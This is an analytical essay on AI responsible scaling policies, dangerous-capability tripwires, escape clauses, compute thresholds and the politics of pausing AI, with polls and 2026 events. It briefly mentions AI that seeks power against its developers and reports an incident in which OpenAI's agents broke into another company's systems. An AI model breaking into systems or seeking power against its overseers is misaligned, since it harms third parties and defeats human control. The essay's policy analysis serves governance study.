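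Security is harder to test this way because one weak point can undermine many good practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, that match levels of security to kinds of attacker. Painter described RAND's third level as strong enough to deter hacking groups that do not work for a state. The higher levels are meant for attacks by states, and experts disagree about whether a company can withstand such attacks for long.

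Someone must also check that the developer ran its tests properly and interpreted them fairly. The early policies called for companies to inform their boards and bring in outside auditors, and Anthropic planned a system for staff to report violations anonymously. Painter warned that publishing test results would achieve little if no independent expert studied them. He also thought companies too easily presented their tests as a general exploration of a model's abilities. A company that relies on its model being unable to do something should be able to say that it kept making the tasks harder until the model began to fail. Otherwise, readers cannot tell how close the model came to the tripwire.

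### Tripwires for other risks

Companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. In his December 2024 paper, Karnofsky proposed five criteria for a good tripwire. It is connected to a plausible threat. Mitigating that threat could be difficult or costly, since developers should adopt easy mitigations as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. Without the mitigations, the potential damage would be very high. The tripwire describes the capability precisely enough to guide the design of a limit eval. Finally, the capability might emerge relatively soon.

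When judging potential damage, Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion. In principle, the mitigations should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits people would lose if a useful model were delayed or restricted. These criteria exclude some serious harms. For example, a model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents and prevent most of the later damage.

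Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some human experts already have, and imagined an AI that acts through a computer as a remote worker would. He arrived at six candidates:

| Tripwire capability | Main danger | Possible limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making a basic chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could carry out an attack | An amateur completes an equally difficult but safe task with the model's help |
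| Raising a moderately funded state weapons programme to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | More countries could secretly develop advanced weapons | People with some expertise use the model on safe versions of work that normally takes top experts |
| Raising a moderately funded state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Attacks on infrastructure and large-scale theft of secrets | Security experts use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
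| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Defenders could not repair flaws quickly enough | Researchers measure how much faster they find flaws with the model |
| Making professional persuasion far more effective per dollar | Manipulated elections, or more political power for the wealthy | A randomised trial compares the model's cost per changed vote with that of ordinary campaigning |
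| Doing the work of a leading company's main AI research teams at similar cost, or greatly accelerating AI progress | New dangers arrive faster than protections | The model attempts real research tasks, and the company watches for faster progress |

The case for these tripwires varies in strength. Karnofsky thought a biological attack could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage, judging by the cost of COVID-19. He was less sure about the two cyber tripwires. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but many years had no attack on that scale. Defenders might also benefit from the same AI as attackers.

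Persuasion is an unusual case because restricting the model might make things worse. If law-abiding users could not use AI for political campaigns, people willing to steal a model or evade its restrictions would have an advantage. Karnofsky therefore thought the best mitigation might sometimes be to let everyone use the model, though this could help wealthy people buy influence. A developer that reached this tripwire would first have to study how the model persuades people and whom it favours.

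Automated AI research differs from the other five capabilities because it could quickly produce all of them. Karnofsky estimated that it might give a company the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of additional researchers, when the leading teams had only a few hundred each. Painter thought that such a company could no longer say confidently what its models could not do. Karnofsky suggested preparing security that could resist strong espionage programmes, a plan for preventing or detecting AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, and international coordination. These go far beyond the mitigations for weapons advice, and researchers did not yet know how to provide some of them.

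Karnofsky developed the list from conversations with company staff, government AI safety institutes and outside experts, and from rough estimates of damage. He called it a sketch, and none of the threats had yet received an in-depth public analysis. People could agree on a list and still think there were other reasons to stop. In *We're Not Ready*, he had written that the most valuable step was to agree that a pause needed preparation, and that people could revise the conditions later.

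### The escape clause

A developer with weaker protections may overtake a cautious one that stops at a tripwire. To address this, METR suggested an escape clause in 2023 that lets a developer set its commitments aside if competitors go ahead without similar protections.

Under METR's version, the developer would have to believe that the risks from other companies' scaling were unacceptably high, and exhaust other ways of preventing them, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It could then continue scaling in some circumstances, while working with governments on immediate limits on every developer, including itself.

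The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would have to say clearly that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks, and accept responsibility for going ahead. METR's sample wording called this a "dire situation" in which the company would seek the US government's views. Testing for dangerous capabilities would continue throughout.

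Painter said this duty was meant to stop companies from pretending they had adequately managed risks when they had not. If several companies announced that they were crossing limits they wished everyone would respect, governments would know what rule the companies wanted and why they were breaking it. Painter hoped this would lead to collective action. But he thought it quite likely that competition would pressure developers to cross their limits, and he acknowledged that METR still had to work out what developers who did so would owe the public. When a British official asked what kind of government intervention a company should request, Painter mentioned legislation or emergency action but did not choose a particular measure.

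Karnofsky gave a shorter example of such a clause in the first Carnegie Endowment paper, which would let a developer abandon its commitments if someone who did not follow them was close to building a more capable model. He referred readers to METR's wording for more detail, but the short version on its own is much more permissive than METR's. It does not require the developer to campaign for regulation first or to admit that its own scaling is unsafe, and a rival's progress is enough to trigger it even if no model is dangerous yet.

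METR's version has a different weakness, because a developer must know the danger is immediate before it can honestly say so. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concluded that the original language was based on an overestimate of how well evaluations would inform the world about risk. A developer might be unable either to show that its model was safe or to convince anyone that it was dangerous. He still thought an RSP should not make responsible companies slow down alone. Anthropic later revised its escape clause as well.

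Under either version, the developer pauses only if a model reaches the tripwire without adequate protections and if competitors don't cause the developer to invoke the clause. A unilateral commitment has only the first condition, because the developer promises to stop whatever its competitors do.

### Limits on computing power, limits on risk and proof of safety

Many proposed treaties would restrict AI based on how much computation is used to train it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Some of these treaties would also prohibit training above a second or third threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts models above 10^25 operations in a special category, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26.

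Unlike a computing limit, an if-then commitment allows a model of any size if the developer's protections match what the model can do. A regulator can apply a computing limit before training starts, without waiting for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it can count chips and estimate how much computation they will perform. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and regulators would have to lower the limit as better algorithms let developers achieve more with less computation.

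The two rules can work together. Scholefield and colleagues recommended a treaty that uses a computing threshold to select models for close oversight. AI safety institutes would supervise audits of those models and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

A numerical risk threshold instead sets the highest probability of harm that society will accept, such as the AI Futures Project's limit of about 1% per company per month. Karnofsky's figure of 10%, by contrast, is the chance that one person would succeed if they tried with the model's help. The danger to society also depends on how many people try. The probability that at least one person succeeds would be zero if nobody tried, and about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) if ten people made independent attempts with a 10% chance each.

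To apply a risk threshold, a developer therefore has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often protections would stop them and how much damage the rest would cause. A tripwire avoids most of these estimates because it depends only on what the model can do. But whoever chooses the tripwire still has to judge them roughly, and the final rule does not show how much risk remains. Later guidance combines the two approaches. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A version of this template includes capability tests, safety margins and procedures for estimating risk and deciding whether to accept it.

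Some proposals put the burden of proof on developers from the start. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". An if-then commitment can include the same duty in its "then" part. Anthropic's first RSP said that its higher safety levels might require such evidence, which it said was generally impossible to produce at the time. The company could keep scaling until a model reached one of those levels, whereas Miotti and Wasil's rule would apply without a tripwire.

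### Where the design does not fit

Karnofsky thought if-then commitments suited disasters that people could prevent by preparing in advance. They are a poor fit for risks that build up through many smaller incidents, because there may be no single capability or event that marks when society should act. A company could therefore keep all its commitments while its products gradually did serious harm. For these risks, Karnofsky thought it might be better to watch for harmful trends and respond to them.

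The commitments may also fail to cover a sudden danger that nobody has imagined. Karnofsky's partial answer is that many threats call for the same protections, so better security for model weights could help against risks that have no tripwire. Shared protections work less well against risks that need a specialised defence.

He described the field as experimental and warned that many of its tests and mitigations might look misguided in a year or two. If dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them. He also admitted that probably no one would ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. People who believe the risks are enormous and imminent may therefore find no version of the framework cautious enough. Others may doubt that anyone can weigh a new technology's harms and benefits in advance, and reject the mitigations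 as burdens based on speculation.

Publishing a model's weights exposes it to the same misuse as theft would, so neither mitigation in Karnofsky's weapons example would work. A strict reading of the commitment would therefore prohibit openly releasing a model with the tripwire capability. A test that revealed the capability only after publication would come too late.

Karnofsky left open whether every tripwire should rule out open release. Public weights let outside researchers study AI without depending on the companies that build it, and they let many more people develop useful applications. He thought some risks might justify stronger protections for a company's private model without justifying the loss of these benefits. A policy might therefore need a higher tripwire for open release than for protecting private models, even though an open model is harder to control. But he noted that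 representatives of Meta, then the best-known developer of open models, had said that some capabilities could make publishing a model's weights irresponsible.

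## The argument that conditional commitments are more achievable than a pause

Karnofsky wanted a global pause but worked on RSPs, because he expected far more people to accept them. His argument in *We’re Not Ready* has four premises:

1. People disagree too much about AI risk to form a large coalition for an immediate pause.
2. People who expect no danger soon can still accept conditions for a pause, because the conditions cost them little unless danger appears.
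3. Once people agree that some conditions would justify a pause, stricter conditions become easier to win.
4. Good regulation is hard to design, so a first attempt that people can revise is better than waiting.

If all four are true, someone who wants to stop AI development today may reduce the risk more by asking for something weaker.

### How far people disagree about the risk

Karnofsky thought views on AI risk were so varied that a large coalition for his preferred pause would be hard to build. Some people considered the dangers distant or ridiculous. Others thought the dangers were real and close but expected researchers to handle them, partly by studying more advanced models, which a pause would prevent. Still others thought the dangers were real but small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

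One reader replied that the public was less divided than the experts. The reader argued that surveys suggested a strongly enforced global pause would get quite a lot of support, and that advocates should use that support. YouGov had found in 2023 that 58% to 61% of respondents, depending on the wording, would support a pause on some kinds of AI development.

Later American polls had similar results. They include Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams reported on another, by the polling firm Data for Progress.

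| Poll and date | Sample | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
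| AI Policy Institute, 10 to 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A choice between no regulation and a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| The same poll | The same voters | A choice between that ban and mandatory safety and security standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| The same poll | The same voters | Whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
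| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

Data for Progress described a bill before Congress to respondents, and 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported it. Gallup also found agreement between the parties when it asked people to choose between safety and speed. Only 9% wanted the government to put fast development ahead of rules for AI safety and data security.

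These results show that the public is willing to consider a pause, but support depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban and no regulation, most chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, support for the ban fell by 42 percentage points. The standards would require companies to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as their use in making biological weapons. Development could continue under these standards, as it can under an if-then commitment when the required protections are in place.

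The second result supports Karnofsky's first premise, since two-thirds of voters preferred safeguards to a halt. But the same voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, so the result does not show support for voluntary RSPs.

People may also support conflicting policies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% wanted an immediate pause. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. Some may have imagined a pause of a few months, and others one that might last decades. The questions also did not mention the drawbacks of a pause, such as delayed medicines or a smaller lead over China.

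The pollsters' interests and methods matter too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause, and the AI Policy Institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels. Still, several organisations that worded their questions differently found majorities of similar size.

### The pause movement in 2025 and 2026

More public figures have joined the cause since 2023. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence soon had more than 50,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians and other public figures from the left and the right.

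In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress.

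On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their evidence included cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology might one day destroy humanity. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

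A court could order a halt without any national coalition behind it. If the plaintiffs won everything they asked for, the pause would be immediate but partial, because the order would bind only five American companies.

### Whether poll support amounts to a coalition

A survey respondent can support a pause in a few seconds and never think about it again. For Karnofsky's purposes, a coalition would need organisations and politicians who agree on a particular measure and keep supporting it when opponents point out its drawbacks. By this standard, the movement was much stronger in 2026 than in 2023 but still divided.

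Possible Democratic presidential candidates were cautious about pausing AI. In Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026), Mike Casca, chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres and declined to comment on halting the technology itself. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centres in three states.

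Opposition to data centres is popular, but people may oppose them for reasons unrelated to the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, does not support data-centre moratoriums because it thinks they fail to address that risk. It reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Data-centre opponents and ControlAI, both sources of support for the pause movement, are therefore pushing for different laws.

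Some groups that fear superintelligence also disagree about a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that when Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them but called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, his organisation joined the lawsuit to stop the companies from developing new models. A group can evidently move quickly towards stronger demands, so any judgement about what is achievable is provisional.

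President Trump was the largest obstacle. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described its development as a race that the United States had to win. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, which improved the prospects for regulation, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

So the polls weaken the first premise without refuting it. Many voters would accept a pause, but most politicians had not yet championed one. A campaigner might reply that politicians follow when someone organises the voters. Karnofsky did not deny this, and thought at least some people should try organising voters, partly to learn whether they could mobilise the public and what partial victories they might win.

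### The charge that insiders make a pause infeasible

If experts call a pause politically impossible, politicians may believe them and dismiss the idea. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) accused people who worked on AI safety of causing the problem they complained about.

Leahy and Alfour said they had often heard people reason that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) would be best but is infeasible. Such people therefore promote a more modest proposal, and keep quiet about the larger aim so that officials will take it seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when each statement was true, because it predictably gave listeners false beliefs.

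Leahy and Alfour also had a practical objection. They said people had repeatedly told them that they were a minority and that most safety experts thought companies could continue scaling acceptably. METR had presented RSPs as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Amodei had used them to portray a moratorium as the most extreme position. Leahy and Alfour argued that AI companies could then cite apparently moderate experts against anyone who asked for a halt. They replied "YOU ARE the Overton window" to people who felt constrained by the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.

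They proposed that METR and Open Philanthropy publicly state that AI progress should stop and that continuing carried a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone. Safety staff and company leaders who agreed would say so too. They would then work together on a plan that did not risk human extinction.

Readers made two main objections. First, they compared RSPs to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that seems more achievable, provided they do not hide their preference. Second, they doubted that most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams believed the proposed statement. If those people did not, Leahy and Alfour were treating sincere disagreement as concealment.

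A third reader, who had experience in animal advocacy, thought social movements had usually needed people who compromised within the political system, and wanted a much more detailed argument before concluding that nobody should compromise. Another thought an uncompromising group could help by making moderate proposals look more reasonable. If so, campaigning for a pause may improve the chances of RSPs.

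Karnofsky's essay meets the test in the minimum-wage example, since he said openly that he would prefer a global pause. He said so partly because agreement with his views might be wider than it seemed, in which case he did not want to be "even a small obstacle to big things happening". He also wanted supporters of RSPs to be candid so that nobody would think they were presenting company policies as better than regulation.

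Karnofsky published an essay explaining that he would rather pause, which answers the charge of concealment. But Leahy and Alfour objected to people who promoted RSPs much more loudly than they expressed their wish for a halt, and one essay does not meet that objection when Karnofsky had spent months promoting RSPs.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that many colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed that he and other researchers "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this in the next decade above 10%. Some insiders did hold the beliefs that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them, though how many did so in 2023 is unknown.

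Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The sequence suggests that candour by insiders can change what leaders are willing to say. But the leaders were also responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Honest statements might have had much less effect in 2023, when nobody could point to such an incident.

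### What sceptics give up by accepting conditions

The second premise depends on how likely each person thinks a condition is to be met. Suppose a tripwire would trigger a one-year pause. Someone who sees a 2% chance of reaching it expects to lose about a week of progress on average, while someone who sees a 50% chance expects to lose six months. A sceptic might therefore accept a conditional pause after rejecting an immediate one, which would delay progress by the full year.

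Experts agreed on conditions more easily than on a halt. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for companies to stop together when tests reveal danger, cites a survey of 51 experts. In the survey, 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and 98% wanted them to test for such capabilities.

This agreement is less useful than the percentage suggests because the word "sufficiently" is vague. Someone who fears today's models and someone who thinks no model will be dangerous for 50 years can both accept the sentence. But a real commitment has to name a capability and a test, and they will disagree about which to choose. The sceptic will want a tripwire that seems remote, while the worried person will want one that the next model might reach.

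Another problem is that the sceptic agrees because the condition seems to demand little, since they expect it never to apply. When a test suggests that it does, the expected delay jumps from a week to a year, and the sceptic has a new reason to dispute the test. People who care most about beating China may find the condition hardest to accept at that moment, because a dangerous model may also be militarily valuable. They may have agreed only because an escape clause would let them continue if a rival did not stop.

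A supporter of RSPs can reply that evidence of danger may also change the sceptic's mind about the risk. OpenAI's behaviour in July 2026 is an example. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, but he said the break-in by OpenAI's agents forced the company to pause its own model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he later saw a possible need to pace development while society adapted. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked another company, whereas an if-then commitment is supposed to stop a developer before that happens.

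Developers also have to pay for testing and security even if danger never appears, and small companies can afford these less easily. The second premise is therefore more convincing about agreement on the principle of a conditional pause than about agreement on the specific thresholds and protections that would make one effective.

### Whether one condition leads to stricter ones

Karnofsky did not expect the first set of conditions to be adequate. He pointed out that people can agree that certain conditions justify a pause without ruling out others. He thought the most valuable step was for them to accept that a pause needed preparation. After that, they would be arguing about when to stop, and evidence could lead them to a stricter answer.

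An opponent can argue that the modest agreement will satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded more. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a pause had much more support when voters thought the alternative was no regulation, so a campaign for RSPs that makes AI look regulated could remove the strongest reason to support a pause. Similarly, the institute found that support for banning local data centres dropped from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules and protections for workers.

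Karnofsky recognised the risk that governments would see RSPs as enough, but he thought it was fairly small and worth accepting. He expected strong public demand to push the law beyond what companies had offered, and he thought industry rules would be especially valuable if that demand never came. He was also uncomfortable opposing an improvement merely because someone might mistake it for a solution.

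Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar gave this argument some support in 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, listed earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop development if their technology became too advanced for their safeguards. The two politicians argued that the companies had done nothing meaningful to back up these promises, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to what they had said. They used conditional commitments to argue for an immediate pause, as Karnofsky had hoped people might use them to justify stricter measures.

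In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state safety laws on advanced AI also called on companies to go further and agree on a framework for pacing development. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading companies prepare a coordinated way to pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The next month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for a slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and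 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

That request is close to what Karnofsky called the most valuable step, since the signatories accepted that the world should have the ability to stop or slow AI before it needs to use it. However, nobody can tell how much the earlier RSPs contributed to the request, because models were improving quickly and the July break-in had given people a much more direct reason for concern.

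The actual restrictions also remained small. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a first experiment, he committed Anthropic to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), who thought AI development needed to stop, found the offer far too weak in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had previously compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres per hour, and Amodei's pacing to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

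The third premise is about whether stricter conditions become easier to win, so Häggström's criticism does not refute it. But the criticism shows that the conditions may have to become much stricter to keep up with risk. If risk grows faster than the conditions tighten, the world can become less safe even if each new agreement is an improvement.

### Whether to start with a rough draft

Karnofsky thought even his preferred global pause would be extremely difficult to design in detail. For a problem like that, he wanted someone to make a first attempt, find its faults and improve it. Companies could start doing this with RSPs immediately, while regulation might take a very long time, and he did not want to rely on it for all the progress.

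This argument is strongest for the technical parts of conditional commitments. No regulator in 2023 knew how to write a good test for weapons advice or judge a company's protections, and companies could learn by trying. The argument is weaker for the political parts, because trial and error works when people can survive the mistakes and whoever revises the rules wants a better result. A faulty rule for a model capable of taking control from humanity might leave no chance to correct it, and a company that can revise its own policy can make it easier to obey.

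Another option is to pause development first and write the rules afterward. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development until a new department had decided how companies must test and secure their models. Companies would then submit plans before development and need federal approval before public deployment. Slow or difficult rule-writing would extend the pause under such a law, whereas under an RSP it adds to the risk, because development continues while companies improve their rules.

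Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory national pause without an international agreement. Karnofsky had similar worries about partial pauses. He could also reply that Congress would have to pass the bill first. The fourth premise therefore depends on the first, because if enough people would support an immediate halt, there is less reason to accept a rough draft in the meantime.

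The reader who had cited the polls raised the more radical objection that a movement might not need carefully designed rules. If the public came to regard work on superintelligence as reckless, researchers, investors and suppliers might abandon it, and the industry could shut down for decades. The reader noted that the companies employed only a few thousand people and that their funding, tens of billions of dollars, was a tiny share of the world's wealth.

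Another reader thought the companies were already too powerful for moral pressure to work, and their spending has grown enormously since. Public hostility could still win elections and block data centres. But moral pressure would fall hardest on the people and countries that care about it, so it might produce a partial pause that leaves the least cautious developers in the lead. Officials can at least enforce a law against people who feel no shame.

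### Christiano's estimate and a worked example

Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped the first RSPs, wrote in October 2023 that if developers adopted very good RSPs and implemented them effectively, the result could be "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He expected tests to give clearer signs of danger before a catastrophe, so that developers could either manage the risk or stop.

Christiano estimated that Anthropic's first ASL-3 threshold had a well over 90% chance of giving a warning before an irreversible catastrophe. Developers would still have to act on the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that tests gave a timely warning in 95% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and that developers then prevented the catastrophe in 95% of those. They would prevent about 90% of catastrophes (0.95 × 0.95), cutting the risk roughly tenfold. A reduction that large would require both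 the tests and the response to work almost every time.

Christiano thought a durable, well-enforced global pause that included computer hardware would cut the risk further. He called this the safest course in an ideal world, but considered it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger and thought it would have major downsides. He believed RSPs could achieve most of the benefit and appeal to people with a wider range of views. He also accepted that a tenfold cut could leave far too much risk. People could reasonably object to private companies imposing even a 1% risk of extinction, and a pessimist might expect more than a 10% risk of global catastrophe even after every developer had adopted a very good RSP.

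A simple calculation shows how his estimate combines with the chance of success. Every number in it is illustrative except the tenfold cut. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if nobody acts. A campaign for RSPs has a 30% chance of getting good ones, which reduce the risk to 1%. The expected risk is then:

0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 1% = 7.3%

A campaign for a global pause has a 5% chance of success, and the pause would reduce the risk to 0.5%:

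0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 0.5% = 9.525%

The pause is the safer policy, but campaigning for it reduces expected risk by less than half a percentage point, compared with 2.7 points for the RSP campaign. With these numbers, the chance of winning a pause would have to rise to about 28% for the two campaigns to reduce expected risk equally.

The result depends on RSPs working as well as Christiano hoped. If good RSPs cut the risk only 1.2-fold, from 10% to about 8.3%, the expected risk becomes:

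0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 8.33% = 9.5%

For someone who doubts that companies can detect danger in time, or that they will obey their own rules, conditional commitments have almost no advantage over a pause campaign. That person may accept everything Karnofsky said about political feasibility and still prefer to campaign for a pause.

The pause campaign could also backfire. If it had an additional 10% chance of producing a bad partial pause that raised the risk to 12%, the expected risk from campaigning for a pause would rise from 9.525% to 9.725%. Karnofsky hesitated to ask for a pause because a bad partial pause was possible.

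So far the calculation treats the two campaigns as separate, but success or failure in one can change the odds for the other. The next table assumes that a global pause would replace the RSPs, and that without a pause the chance of good RSPs stays at 30%.

| Effect of the RSP campaign on the chance of a global pause | Expected risk if RSPs cut risk tenfold | Expected risk if they cut it 1.2-fold |
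|---|---|---|
| It eliminates the chance | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| It leaves the chance at 5% | 6.96% | 9.05% |
| It doubles the chance to 10% | 6.62% | 8.6% |

If RSPs work very well, getting them adopted matters more than how the campaign for them affects the chance of a pause. But most of the possible benefit comes from that effect if RSPs work poorly, so an RSP campaign that eliminated the chance of a pause would achieve almost nothing more than the pause campaign.

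Demanding a pause can also change the odds of getting RSPs. The reader who defended uncompromising groups suggested that companies might adopt them to avoid something worse. Suppose the pause campaign keeps its 5% chance of success, and good RSPs are still possible if it fails. With the tenfold cut, the pause campaign does better than an RSP campaign that has eliminated the chance of a pause, provided good RSPs then have at least a 26% chance. With the 1.2-fold cut, a chance of about 2% is enough.

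Christiano believed RSPs would make effective regulation easier by giving officials information, experience and a policy they could gradually improve. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations about promoting RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

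## How the view bore on Open Philanthropy's funding

Open Philanthropy spent tens of millions of dollars on AI evaluations after Karnofsky began to promote safety standards, but it is harder to show that he was the reason. He went on leave from running the organisation eight months before it first asked researchers for new evaluations on a large scale, and the staff who wrote that request had their own reasons for it.

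### The requests of November 2023

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy published two requests for research proposals to fund. The larger was for benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure how close AI agents were to doing consequential work in the real world. An agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as clicking through a website, and feeds the results back to the model. Open Philanthropy offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and closed the request in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

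The second request covered other studies of what language models could do, such as randomised trials of whether they make people more productive at work. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it was more likely to reject these proposals, and closed the request in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants.

Existing benchmarks mostly consisted of self-contained questions for chatbots or simple tasks for agents, such as finding a fact online. Even if an agent did all of these perfectly, experts could still disagree about whether it would soon replace professionals, help cause mass destruction or automate AI research. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted the hardest tasks to take a human expert at least a few hours. It cited the autonomy tests in Anthropic's first RSP as an example of suitable difficulty.

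The organisation hoped that such tests would bring people with very different expectations closer to agreement. High scores should make a sceptic more open to the possibility of extreme near-term risks, and low scores should reassure someone who thought a catastrophe was imminent. Policymakers could then match safety and security requirements to the danger. If-then commitments depend on the same kind of evidence, but Open Philanthropy also wanted to forecast effects on jobs, which have little to do with tripwires.

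### The survey on speeding up AI

Ajeya Cotra, who led the requests, worried that better measurement might accelerate AI. A good benchmark could reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help developers improve their models faster. She also worried about the "unilateralist's curse." If many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic may take it even when most others think it harmful.

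So she sent a survey to 47 senior people who had worked full-time on extreme risks from AI for several years, with a deadline of 8 September 2023. Cotra (2023) reported in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* that 30 of them replied. Eleven thought the project would do more good than harm, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned towards thinking it harmful. Their first instincts were more divided, with 16 in favour and 11 torn. Open Philanthropy then went ahead with the project.

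Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, opponents would still have been a minority, at 18 out of 47, or 38%. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and the respondents included Christiano, Hubinger and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. She also told people to ignore what else the money and effort could achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the most favourable answer available and still thought there was a roughly 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. The survey was a reasonable check on whether the requests would do harm, but it could not show that evaluations deserved the money more than other work.

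Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered "no idea", made the objection closest to the case for a pause. He thought evaluations might create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared. He would have preferred people to work immediately on hard limits on capabilities. He wrote that tests could help enforce such limits, but he did not expect people to use them that way. Oliver Habryka leaned in favour. He thought that fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million were probably worth funding, but that a $5 million run to train advanced models in game environments would be bad.

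Cotra's email to the participants is the best evidence of her motives. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought two benefits outweighed this harm: convincing people that such AI might be near, if it was, and "enabling a regime of precautions gated to capabilities", which is another way of describing if-then commitments.

### Where the money went

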